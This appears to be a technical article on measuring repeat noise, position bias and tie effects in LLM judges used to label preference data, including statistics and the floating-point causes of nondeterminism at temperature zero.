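# Self-contradiction and position bias in LLM judges at temperature zero: measurement and safeguards before using their preference labels

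## What it means for a judge model to contradict itself

Developers of large language models often need to know which of two answers to a question is better. Human readers are slow and expensive, so developers often give the comparison to another language model. That model, together with its prompt and settings, is called a judge. On each call, the judge returns a verdict that the first answer is better, that the second is better or, where the prompt allows it, that the two tie. Developers use these verdicts to rank models and to produce training data for new ones. But a judge can return different verdicts on the same two answers, either when a developer repeats the identical request or when the developer swaps the order of the answers. Both happen even at temperature zero, a setting that many users expect to remove all randomness from a model's output.

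Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, illustrate the problem with a sum. The question is to compute 1 + ... + 100. One answer is the bare number 5050. The other shows the working, (1 + 100) × 100 / 2, and arrives at the same number. Their design needs four calls to the judge, two with the answers in one order and two with the answers swapped. Suppose the verdicts come back like this:

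| Call | First answer | Second answer | Verdict | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bare number | working shown | second | working shown |
| 2 | bare number | working shown | first | bare number |
| 3 | working shown | bare number | second | bare number |
| 4 | working shown | bare number | second | bare number |

Calls 3 and 4 agree, so the verdict in that order is stable over two tries. Calls 1 and 2 disagree on identical input, which is a flip on repetition. In calls 1 and 3, the judge picks the second slot both times, although it holds a different answer each time, so this flip follows the order of the answers.

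If a developer makes only one call in each order, the result depends on which calls they happen to get. With calls 2 and 3, the judge prefers the bare number in both positions and appears unaffected by order. With calls 1 and 3, the same judge on the same pair appears to have position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it stands in the prompt. One call per order is not enough to distinguish the two kinds of contradiction, so Shi and colleagues treat stability under repetition as a precondition for measuring position bias.

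Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, print a real case. The question was about business etiquette in Japan, and OpenAI's GPT-4 compared an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. With the GPT-3.5 answer first, GPT-4 found it the more detailed of the two and cited its advice on dress code and language. With the Vicuna answer first, GPT-4 found that one more detailed, citing its points about titles and eye contact. Each explanation names things that really are in the winning answer, so someone who read only one of them would see nothing wrong. (The case has one call per order, so chance may have played some part in it.)

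### From verdict to training data

The prompt in the Japan case instructs the judge to weigh factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, then give a short explanation followed by a letter for the verdict. It also includes an instruction to avoid position bias, but this evidently did not help. The prompt has to count as part of the judge because its wording can change the verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two OpenAI models two differently worded prompts for the same decision, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 comparisons.

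When a judge's verdict enters a training set, the preference label keeps only the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a cheap method for building such sets that adds this triple to the data after each comparison. Its judge scores each answer separately from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the scores determine the label. Scoring answers separately removes the first and second positions, but the scores can still change between identical calls. In Yagubyan's repeated scoring at temperature 1, about 45% of the variance was noise of this kind.

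The triple has no field for the order of the answers, the number of calls or the margin of victory, so a label from a pair on which the judge gives inconsistent verdicts looks the same as one from a pair with an obvious winner.

Training on such labels usually takes one of two routes. The older one goes through a reward model, a network that gives any answer a single numerical score. Developers fit it under an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model:

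P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which maps a difference of zero to a probability of one half and a large positive difference to a probability near one. Fitting finds the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

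Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. DPO replaces the reward model's score r with β log(π/π_ref), where π is the answer's probability under the model in training, π_ref is its probability under a fixed reference copy, and β is a constant that sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. Each label then acts on the language model directly, making the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so. The update is largest when the model's implied ranking disagrees with the label. This is sensible if the label is right, but if the label is backwards and the model had ranked the pair correctly, it produces a large step in the wrong direction.

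The Bradley–Terry formula allows some contradiction, since it predicts that two nearly equal answers will each win about half of their comparisons. But it contains only the answers' scores, with no term for the order in which the judge saw them. If order affects the verdicts, the fit attributes that effect to quality or noise.

Small projects can filter a judge's preferences for consistency and train on them with a very simple setup. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a judge compared 382 pairs twice, and the two passes agreed on 307. Of those, 240 were used directly in DPO as preferred and rejected answers, and the rest were held out.

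### Why temperature zero looks like a guarantee

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Temperature is the number the model divides the raw scores by before converting them, so a lower temperature widens the differences between the scores.

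A judge that has finished its explanation might have two candidates for the verdict, "A" with a score of 2.0 and "B" with a score of 1.5. If all other tokens have negligible probability, the judge prints "A" 62% of the time at temperature 1, 73% at 0.5, and more than 99% at 0.1. Temperature zero is the limit, where the model always prints the highest-scoring token. This is called greedy decoding.

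At temperature zero, a judge model should always give the same answer to the same prompt. It should compute the same scores each time and so choose the same highest-scoring token at every step, repeating both the explanation and the final letter. Shi and colleagues seem to have reasoned similarly when they ran their repetition test at temperature 1 "to generate nontrivial results".

A judge model can return different verdicts on the same input even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines reports in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that output varies at this setting both on commercial services and on common open-source serving programs run on a user's own hardware, because a server's load can slightly change the scores it computes. Yagubyan had GPT-4.1-mini judge 29 pairs of answers ten times each at temperature zero, and the verdicts were not unanimous on 7 of them. On one pair,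 half the calls differed from the most common verdict. It is unclear how much of this is noise from repetition alone, because the main experiment shuffled the order of the answers between trials. If the temperature-zero runs did the same, some of these flips are order effects.

Even on a perfectly deterministic server, a judge model can change its preference when the answers are swapped, because the swapped prompt is a different input and greedy decoding can only make outputs repeatable for identical inputs. Some developers also cannot choose temperature zero. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, which documents an Anthropic model on Amazon's cloud, lists 1.0 as the only temperature a user may set.

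### Repeatability, order-indifference and correctness

Calling a judge "consistent" can mean that it returns the same verdict on identical calls (repeatability) or that it picks the same answer when the two answers swap positions (order invariance). The word also suggests that the judge is correct, meaning that the answer it picks is the better one.

A judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable, but swapping the answers always changes the winner. It is right half the time when the better answer is placed at random, and every time when the test set puts the better answer first. This matters in practice because RewardBench, a collection of 2,981 pairs for testing judges, always puts the preferred answer first, and Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) randomised the positions before using it in *Reliability without Validity*.

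In the same study, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges at temperature zero and found milder versions of the always-first judge among models in real use. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest repeatability they measured, 0.992 where 1 is perfect, but also the worst position bias. Over both orders, one slot received about 69% of the wins it awarded, while a judge with no position bias would give each slot half. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was similar, with repeatability of 0.988 and about 62% of wins going to one slot. A developer who tested the judges only by repeating the same question would have ranked Qwen 3 8B as the best in the study.

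Repeatability and position bias are not completely independent, because a judge with the greatest possible position bias picks the same slot on every call and is therefore perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues go slightly too far when they call the two mathematically orthogonal. Short of that extreme, though, you can infer very little about one from the other. A judge that tosses a coin shows the opposite combination to Qwen's. Over many pairs it favours neither slot, but it contradicts itself on half of all repeats. It also contradicts itself on half of all swaps, so a changed winner after a swap need not come from position bias.

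If one answer in a pair is better, a judge that is always correct must also be repeatable and indifferent to order. A contradiction therefore proves an error, even without a human label to check against. If a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders and changes its pick on 20 of them, at least 20 of its 200 verdicts are wrong, whichever answer is better in each pair. Contradictions are easy to look for, but their count gives only the minimum number of errors, because a judge can also make the same wrong pick every time.

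Zheng and colleagues give an example of an error that involves no contradiction. A shopper buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. One answer put the total at $115 and the other at $295. GPT-4 calculated $295 and judged the second answer correct, although it got $280 when asked the question alone. The wrong answer had apparently misled it, and that could happen in either order and on every repeat. The resulting label would train a model towards $295. When the same researchers added worked examples to the prompt, the share of cases in which GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but they warned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

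Arithmetic has right answers, but for a travel blog or a piece of advice, "correct" can only mean something like "what careful people would choose", and careful people disagree. Some researchers therefore split a judge's reliability into several measures. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), for instance, measures agreement with reference labels separately from resistance to biases, and also tests whether different judges make the same mistakes and whether an outsider can audit the procedure.

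### Where the practice came from

Zheng and colleagues tried using language models as judges in a March 2023 blog post, as other groups were doing around the same time. Their paper that June made the practice popular and was the first systematic study of it. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, and compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 human experts, mostly graduate students. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time.

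These figures did a lot to establish the method, but they leave out ties, which included every pair on which GPT-4 contradicted itself across the two orders. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 63% of the time. GPT-4 still compared well with people, but the 85% figure excludes its visible contradictions.

The paper tested order effects on deliberately hard cases. The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced two very similar answers, and showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent results on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first on 75% of pairs. Some pairs probably had no better answer, so these results are better evidence of how judges behave when answers differ little in quality than of their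 everyday error rate.

MT-Bench used its judges to rank models, and many leaderboards still do. Position bias does fairly little harm to rankings if a developer randomises the order over thousands of comparisons, because every model then appears first about equally often. It is a bigger problem in training data. Randomising the order stops the first slot from winning systematically, but each label is still used as a separate example, whether it is right or wrong.

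Judges now label training data on a large scale. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 picked the winners and losers in 125,000 pairs for the DPO stage of the open model Olmo 3. Another 125,000 pairs needed no judge because each paired a large model's answer with a small model's. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, found that the two kinds of data brought different gains, and that DPO worked best when the preferred answer was much better than the rejected one. Choosing such pairs may also reduce contradictions, because Shi and colleagues found that judges more often choose the same answer in both orders when the gap in quality is wide.

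The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar policy, based on scores, for a family of Japanese models. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b graded four answers to each prompt, and the developers kept pairs whose scores were far apart. For safety prompts, they accepted a one-point gap if the better answer scored above 3. In Yagubyan's tests of two other judges, on a ten-point scale and at temperature 1, a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points.

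## How to measure repeat noise and order effects

A developer can measure both kinds of contradiction without human labels, because the test only compares the judge with itself. The developer first draws a random sample of the pairs the judge will label. A public benchmark is a poor substitute, because its pairs may be closer in quality or further apart than the developer's own. The developer then calls the judge at least four times on each sampled pair, twice with answer X first and twice with answer Y first, using the prompt, settings and model version planned for the real labelling.

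A verdict for "the first answer" means X in one order and Y in the other, so the developer has to convert each verdict to the answer that won before comparing verdicts. The developer should also record the winner's position, which shows the direction of an order effect. Ties and outputs with no readable verdict need separate categories. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, about 24% of the calls gave no readable verdict. The verdict came last in the output, and the model had sometimes repeated itself until it hit the output limit. Forcing the output into fixed fields for the explanation and the verdict raised the readable share to at least 99.8% in the main runs. A fixed format can change how a model reasons, so the test and the labelling should use the same format.

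The model also has to generate a new response for each call. Some services store a response and return it when a request is repeated, which makes an unstable judge look stable. Norman and colleagues disabled response caching and ran three to five evaluations of each pair, with both orders in every run. Ayyagari did nothing to prevent caching and therefore treats the measured rates as lower bounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark. This rules out full caching, which would have produced no changes, but partial caching could have hidden some flips. Ayyagari suggests adding a meaningless string to each prompt in future runs. The prompts would then no longer be identical, so switching caching off is cleaner where the service allows it.

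### Two quantities called "flip rate"

Suppose a judge compares responses X and Y ten times in the same order, and picks X nine times and Y once. Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of calls that differ from the most common verdict, which is 10% here. Ayyagari uses the same name for the share of pairs of calls that disagree. Ten calls form 45 pairs, and the call that picked Y disagrees with the other nine, so this flip rate is 9/45, or 20%. Below, "repeat flip rate" means Yagubyan's measure and "repeat disagreement" means Ayyagari's. Shi and colleagues report repetition stability, which is one minus the repeat flip rate, averaged over the questions.

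If the less common verdict has a chance f on each call, two independent calls disagree when one of them gives that verdict and the other does not:

repeat disagreement = f(1 − f) + (1 − f)f = 2f(1 − f)

For f = 0.1 this is 0.18. (The 20% above is an estimate from only ten calls.) Repeat disagreement is almost twice the repeat flip rate when flips are rare, and both equal one half when the judge is equally likely to give either verdict. A paper that reports a 3% flip rate and another that reports 6% disagreement may therefore be describing equally noisy judges.

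The formula holds for a single pair in a single order, but applying it to an average gives the wrong result. Suppose the judge always gives the same label on nine pairs and gives each of two labels half the time on a tenth. The average flip rate and the average disagreement are both 5%, but putting 0.05 into the formula gives 9.5%.

With only a few calls, repeat disagreement is a better measure than the flip rate. If the true f is 0.3, the flip rate computed from two or three calls averages 0.21, because in such a small sample the calls often all agree by chance, or the most common verdict isn't the one the judge usually gives. The disagreement between two calls averages 0.42, which is the correct value, 2f(1 − f).

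An average disagreement rate also doesn't show whether the noise is spread across all pairs or concentrated in a few. Ayyagari therefore splits repeat disagreement into the share of pairs that are unstable, meaning the judge's verdict changes at least once across repeated calls, and the average disagreement within those pairs. In a pilot with 50 pairs and ten calls per pair, 20% of pairs were unstable, and within them 32.2% of the pairs of calls disagreed. Multiplying the two gives the overall rate of 6.4%. This split is useful for training data because a developer can drop or re-judge a small group of unstable pairs. But the share of unstable pairs grows with the number of calls per pair, so it is only comparable between tests that made the same number of calls.

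### Separating noise from order

Let p be the chance that X wins when it stands first, and q the chance that X wins when it stands second. A judge without any order effect on this pair has p = q, whatever their common value. If one call in each order names different winners, either X won only when it stood first or it won only when it stood second:

swap disagreement = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Repeat disagreement is 2p(1 − p) in one order and 2q(1 − q) in the other, and the average of the two is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting this average from the swap disagreement gives

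p + q − 2pq − (p + q − p² − q²) = p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)²

Subtracting the average repeat disagreement from the swap disagreement leaves (p − q)², the square of the difference that order makes. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, the swap disagreement is 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. The repeat disagreements are 0.18 and 0.42, which average 0.30. The difference is 0.36, or 0.6 squared. The derivation assumes that the calls are independent, which is another reason to avoid cached responses.

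One call per order cannot separate repeat noise from order effects. A judge that always picks X when X is first, and tosses a coin when X is second, has the same 50% swap disagreement as one that always tosses a coin, but half of the first judge's disagreement comes from order. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about judges that give scores. It needs three runs per item to split the variation in scores into components, since "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor".

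With two calls per order, you can estimate the average of (p − q)² by scoring each pair and averaging the scores. A pair scores 1 if the judge picked the same slot on all four calls, −½ if the two calls disagreed in both orders, and 0 otherwise. For example, if 40 of 200 pairs score 1 and 12 score −½, the estimate is (40 − 6)/200 = 0.17. The standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √200, is about 0.03, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.11 to 0.23.

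A single pair provides very little evidence on this scale. In the 1 + ... + 100 example from the previous section, the judge gave two different verdicts in one order and the same verdict twice in the other, so the pair counts as 0. Calls 1 and 3 looked like position bias, but the four calls together give no evidence for it.

Subtracting repeat noise from the swap rate can change how two judges compare. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had models judge pairs of news summaries, and repeated part of the test in three identical passes over 300 pairs in both orders. GPT-OSS-120b changed its preferred summary after a swap on 21–26% of pairs, depending on the pass, and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 31–33%. When identical calls were repeated, GPT-OSS-120b changed its preference on 14.9% of them and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 4.1%. Subtracting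 these rates leaves an order effect of 6–11 points for GPT-OSS-120b and 27–29 for DeepSeek-V3.1, a wider gap than between the raw swap rates.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a similar noise baseline in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* for a related task, sorting sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. At temperature 0.7, they ran the same prompt twice, then again with the grade numbering reversed. GPT-5.4 changed 5.0% of its answers on repetition and 10.0% after the reversal. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed 13.0% and 14.5%, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers tested these differences with McNemar's test, which uses only the items that flipped in one comparison but not the other.

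A weakness of this design is that it measures noise in only one order. In the example with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, a developer who repeated only the calls with X first would get an order effect of 0.66 − 0.18 = 0.48, and one who repeated only the other order would get 0.24. The correct figure is 0.36. Wang and colleagues used no noise baseline at temperature zero because they assumed that greedy decoding is deterministic, but this assumption often fails on commercial services.

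A judge can have the same repeat noise in both orders and still have a strong order effect. If it prefers a given model's answer with probability p in one order and q in the other, two repeats disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) in the first order and 2q(1 − q) in the second. These are equal when q = p, but also when q = 1 − p. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the noise is 18% in both orders, although the judge mostly chooses by position. Ayyagari ran 80 prompts ten times in each order and found almost the same repeat disagreement for Claude Haiku 4.5, 2.86% and 2.89%. Of the two models being compared, the same one won overall in both orders, and Ayyagari concluded that position bias was ruled out for this pair. But an unchanged overall winner shows only that any order effect was too small to overturn the total. Ayyagari does warn that one model was clearly stronger than the other, which could hide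 an order effect on close pairs.

### Which slot the judge favours

Shi and colleagues define position consistency as the share of pairs on which the same answer wins in both orders. If the judge cannot declare a tie, the swap flip rate is one minus position consistency. Neither measure shows which position the judge favors.

To measure the direction of the bias, Norman and colleagues take the share of all verdicts, over both orders, that favor the first-placed answer, and report its distance from one half (the first-slot index). Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs once in each order. The same answer wins twice on 140 pairs, the first slot wins twice on 45, and the second slot wins twice on 15. The swap flip rate is 60/200, or 30%. The first slot wins once on each of the 140 consistent pairs and twice on each of the 45, for 230 of 400 verdicts, or 57.5%. The first-slot index is therefore only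 0.075.

If 30 of the 60 flips favour the first slot and 30 favour the second, the first slot wins 200 of 400 verdicts and the index is zero, even though the judge changes its preferred answer on 30% of pairs. In terms of p and q, the first-slot share is ½ + (p − q)/2, averaged over the pairs, so the index is half the size of the average of p − q. Positive and negative differences cancel in that average, but not in the average of (p − q)².

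Such cancellation happens in practice. On all 1,200 of Zarei and colleagues' pairs, with the summaries placed before the article, GPT-OSS-120b picked the first slot twice on 11.3% of pairs and the second slot twice on 12.3%. Its first-slot index would be 0.005, close to the lowest values Norman and colleagues measured on their own data, although it reversed itself on 23.7% of pairs. The three passes showed that some of those reversals are repeat noise, which favors both slots equally.

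Repeat noise inflates the swap flip rate but does not, on average, inflate the index, so a developer who has made only one call per order can still detect a one-sided bias. In the 45–15 example, a judge with no overall lean would produce a split this uneven about once in ten thousand tries. With a 30–30 split, the developer cannot tell whether the flips are noise or order effects that favor the first position on some pairs and the second on others.

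Shi and colleagues propose preference fairness as a finer measure of direction. They count the flips towards the first slot (F) and towards the second (S), and weight each count by its own share of all flips:

raw score = S × S/(F + S) − F × F/(F + S)

They then rescale the result so that −1 means every pair flips to the first slot and +1 means every pair flips to the second. They intended the weighting to combine the strengths of two older measures, but the numerator is S² − F² = (S − F)(S + F), so the whole expression reduces to S − F. In the 200-pair example this is 15 − 45 = −30. If the extremes are −200 and +200, preference fairness is −0.15, which is twice the first-slot index with a sign attached. The sign is useful, but opposite flips still cancel out, as they do in the index.

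### What ties do to the measures

Once a judge may declare a tie, two calls in opposite orders can end in four ways. Zarei and colleagues keep them separate, and their results for GPT-5-mini, with the article placed before the summaries, show why:

| Outcome over the two orders | No tie allowed | Tie allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer wins twice | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| Same slot wins twice | 27.1% | 12.8% |
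| Tie in one order only | – | 26.4% |
| Tie in both orders | – | 12.6% |

Allowing ties cut the swap flip rate by more than half, to 12.8%, when only full reversals counted as flips. The rate rose to 39.2% when a tie in only one order also counted. Zarei and colleagues also report that 21.0% of the pairs with a winner in both orders were reversed. All three figures come from the same verdicts, so a swap flip rate means little unless readers know how ties were counted.

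Shi and colleagues count a tie in both orders as consistent, and a tie in one order as a flip towards whichever position won in the other. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, a stable judge likewise reverses its "A" and "B" verdicts after a swap and keeps its ties. Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Council*, avoided ties with a four-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". They ignored differences in strength, so a judge that found the same answer much better in one order and slightly better in the other counted as consistent.

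For repeated calls, Ayyagari counts a change from a win to a tie as a full disagreement. Noise can still be separated from order effects if a tie is treated as a third outcome. Swap disagreement minus average repeat disagreement then equals half the sum, over the three outcomes (X, Y and tie), of the squared difference in each outcome's probability between the two orders.

Allowing ties also raises the maximum repeat flip rate from 50% to two thirds, because the most common verdict must take at least half the calls with two outcomes but only a third with three. Yagubyan reports an item with a flip rate of 56%, which means that the judge divided its calls among all three verdicts and the most common one took 44%. Yagubyan's description of this item as worse than a fair coin is imprecise, because a coin has only two outcomes.

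Ties can make the first-slot index nonzero even when a judge favors neither slot. For example, if a judge ties on 40% of calls and picks each slot on 30%, the first slot's share is 0.3, which is 0.2 away from one half. Excluding ties, or counting each tie as half a win for each slot, brings the index back to zero.

Chance-level consistency also depends on how often the judge declares a tie, as *mimeo* (2026) points out for its own swap tests. If a judge ignores the answers and picks the first slot with probability a, the second with probability b and a tie with probability t, its two verdicts match after a swap with probability 2ab + t². If it picks the two slots equally often, this is 50% without ties, 36% with 20% ties and 66% with 80% ties. A judge that nearly always declares a tie will therefore look very consistent even if it ignores the answers.

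*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) adds a check for judges that can declare a tie. The judge compares two identical answers, and any verdict other than a tie counts as an error. The check is easy to run and needs no labels, but identical answers are rare in preference data.

### Cohen's kappa

None of these measures says whether the judge is right. For that the developer needs human labels for at least part of the sample, and usually reports the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. Suppose a human and a judge compare 100 pairs, with the better answer in a random position:

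| | Human picks first | Human picks second |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks first | 45 | 15 |
| Judge picks second | 5 | 35 |

They agree on 80 pairs. The judge picks the first answer 60% of the time and the human 50%, so two unrelated raters with these habits would agree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50% of pairs. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the raters actually gain:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

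The same 80% can be worth much less. If the judge and the human each picked the first answer on 85 of 100 pairs, chance alone would produce 74.5% agreement, and kappa would be 0.22. *HealthCraft* (2026), a training environment for emergency medicine, shows this in repeated grading by the same judge. On long records the judge agreed with itself 92.0% of the time with a kappa of only 0.31, and on medium-length records 72.9% of the time with a kappa of 0.54. It marked almost everything in the long records as satisfied, which left little room above chance. (The long records supplied only 25 of the 100 graded criteria.)

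Raw agreement and kappa should be computed on the same pairs, because ties can distort the comparison. Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement with human labels on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34–41 percentage points for all 21 judges, so that a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third among three balanced verdicts, but at that chance level 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.775. Their raw agreement leaves out every pair that the human called a tie. If their kappa includes those pairs, that would explain most of the gap. When ties count, GPT-4's agreement with experts on MT-Bench is 66%, which gives a kappa of 0.49 at the same chance level, close to the reported 0.48.

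Even when kappa is high, the remaining errors can still cause harm. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated studies that run significance tests directly on a judge's output and found that false findings remain a risk even when the judge agrees well with humans. Proposed cut-offs for kappa belong with the audits that tested judges against people.

### How many pairs the test needs

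The 30% in the 200-pair example is an estimate, and another sample of 200 would give a somewhat different figure. A Wilson interval is a good way to express this for a simple proportion. With an observed share r among n pairs, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[ r + z²/2n ± z √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

For r = 0.30 and n = 200, the Wilson interval runs from 24% to 37%. Unlike the textbook formula, it still gives a usable range when the judge never flips. Wang and colleagues saw no flips when they repeated 200 items with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but by the Wilson interval the true rate could still be as high as 1.9%. The bootstrap, another common method, draws many new samples from the data and measures how much the result varies. Arawjo warns against it for evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

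| Pairs in the sample | Interval if 5% flip | Interval if 30% flip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2–11.2% | 22–40% |
| 200 | 2.7–9.0% | 24–37% |
| 500 | 3.4–7.3% | 26–34% |
| 1,000 | 3.8–6.5% | 27–33% |

A hundred pairs are enough to distinguish a judge that flips on 5% of pairs from one that flips on 30%. Distinguishing 25% from 30% takes well over a thousand pairs if each judge gets its own sample. Giving both judges the same pairs usually reduces the number needed, because the difficulty of the pairs then affects both. Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many pairs.

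For estimating an overall rate, it is better to make the minimum of four calls per pair and spend the rest of the budget on more pairs. Ten calls on each of 20 pairs show in detail how the judge behaves on those pairs, but those pairs are still only 20 draws from the data the developer wants to label. More calls per pair help when the developer wants to know which individual labels are unstable.

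All of these intervals assume that the pairs are independent. Preference sets often contain several pairs from one prompt, and a judge that wavers on one of them may waver on the others. *EgoIntent* (2026), which audits items taken from videos, gives this as a reason to treat its own Wilson intervals as descriptive. The usual correction divides the number of items by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

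Here m is the number of items per group, and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) used this formula to plan an audit of 480 items, 48 from each of ten medical questions. Even a correlation of 0.05 would give a design effect of 3.35, so the 480 items would be only as precise as about 143 independent ones. The easiest remedy is to sample one pair per prompt. If that leaves too few pairs, the developer can keep several per prompt and estimate the interval by resampling whole prompts rather than single pairs.

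## Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

At temperature zero, any variation between repeated runs has to come from the model's raw scores, which shift slightly with the server's load. Even some providers overlook this. Cohere's documentation page *Temperature*, for example, says that "a temperature of 0 will always yield the same output".

### From rounding to a different token

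Computers store fractional numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round away the rest. In a format that keeps three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, so adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 4 from left to right ends at 1,000. Adding 1,000 + 4 and 4 + 4 separately gives 1,000 and 8, and their total of 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The exact sum is 1,012. Thinking Machines added one set of eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

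A language model computes its scores through a long chain of such sums. Kernels, the small programs that carry out the sums on a graphics processor (GPU), use whichever order of addition keeps the hardware busy. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two processing units and rows of four numbers. If there is only one row, the kernel splits it so that each unit adds two of the numbers. If there are four rows, each unit can take whole rows and add the numbers in each from left to right. With the numbers above, the same row comes to 1,010 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

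The rows represent different users' requests, which a server processes together in a batch. A busy server adds new requests and drops finished ones between tokens, so the batch size keeps changing while a judge is writing its verdict. A change in batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, which can change the rounding and the scores. Most standard kernels are not batch-invariant, meaning that a request's result can depend on the rest of the batch.

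The shifts are tiny and matter only when the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two greedy runs on the same question under different serving configurations. Where the runs diverged, the first gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The second gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so it continued with "have", and from then on each run was building on a different text. The logit gap between the two words was about 0.12 in the first run and almost zero in the second.

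### Why "parallel threads" is the wrong explanation

Thinking Machines rejects the popular explanation that answers vary at temperature zero because a GPU runs thousands of threads in parallel and the order of addition depends on which happen to finish first. It quotes a paper by Yuan and colleagues as an example of this view. The paper describes the order as "determined by thread scheduling".

Its counterexample multiplies the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and gets a result identical to the last bit every time, although the calculation is heavily parallel. Thread timing would matter if many cores added to one running total as they finished, but the kernels that generate text normally either leave a whole sum to one core or combine the partial sums in a fixed order. Multiplying one row of a matrix alone gives a different result from multiplying it together with 2,047 other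 rows, but this difference is also the same on every try.

A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would therefore return the same outputs. But a user cannot see or control other users' requests, so the output looks random to that user. Thinking Machines expects the same problem on servers without GPUs.

Yuan and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this account. They varied the batch size, GPU type and number of GPUs, all of which can change the order of addition without any randomness in thread timing.

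On an idle server, each repeated call runs in a batch of one, so a judge may give the same answer every time in a repeat test and then contradict itself once the labelling job fills the server with requests. A developer who controls the server should run the test under the load planned for the real job.

### A thousand completions of one prompt

Thinking Machines tested the effect on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B by generating 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero. Each was 1,000 tokens long, and 80 different texts resulted. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The most common full text appeared only 78 times, so most of the differences began later, among the completions that said Queens. With batch-invariant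 kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

Those kernels made the server slower. On one GPU with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 completions of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better kernel for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones, cut this to 42 seconds.

### How close the top two tokens have to be

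Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how small the logit gap has to be before batching can change a token. They fed fixed texts to Qwen2.5-0.5B and recorded its leading candidates for the next token at 32,640 positions. They ran each text alone, alone again as a control, and then in a batch of 32. Batching changed the top token at 62 positions (0.19%), while the control changed none.

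Only 1,405 of the 32,640 positions had a logit gap below 0.05. All 62 flips occurred at these positions, about 4% of which flipped.

This run used float16, a 16-bit number format. The researchers then compared three formats on a single GPU:

| Format | Binary digits stored | Smallest shift in the logit gap | Flips in 32,640 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 320 |
| float16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 45 |
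| float32 | 23 | 0.000001 | 0 |

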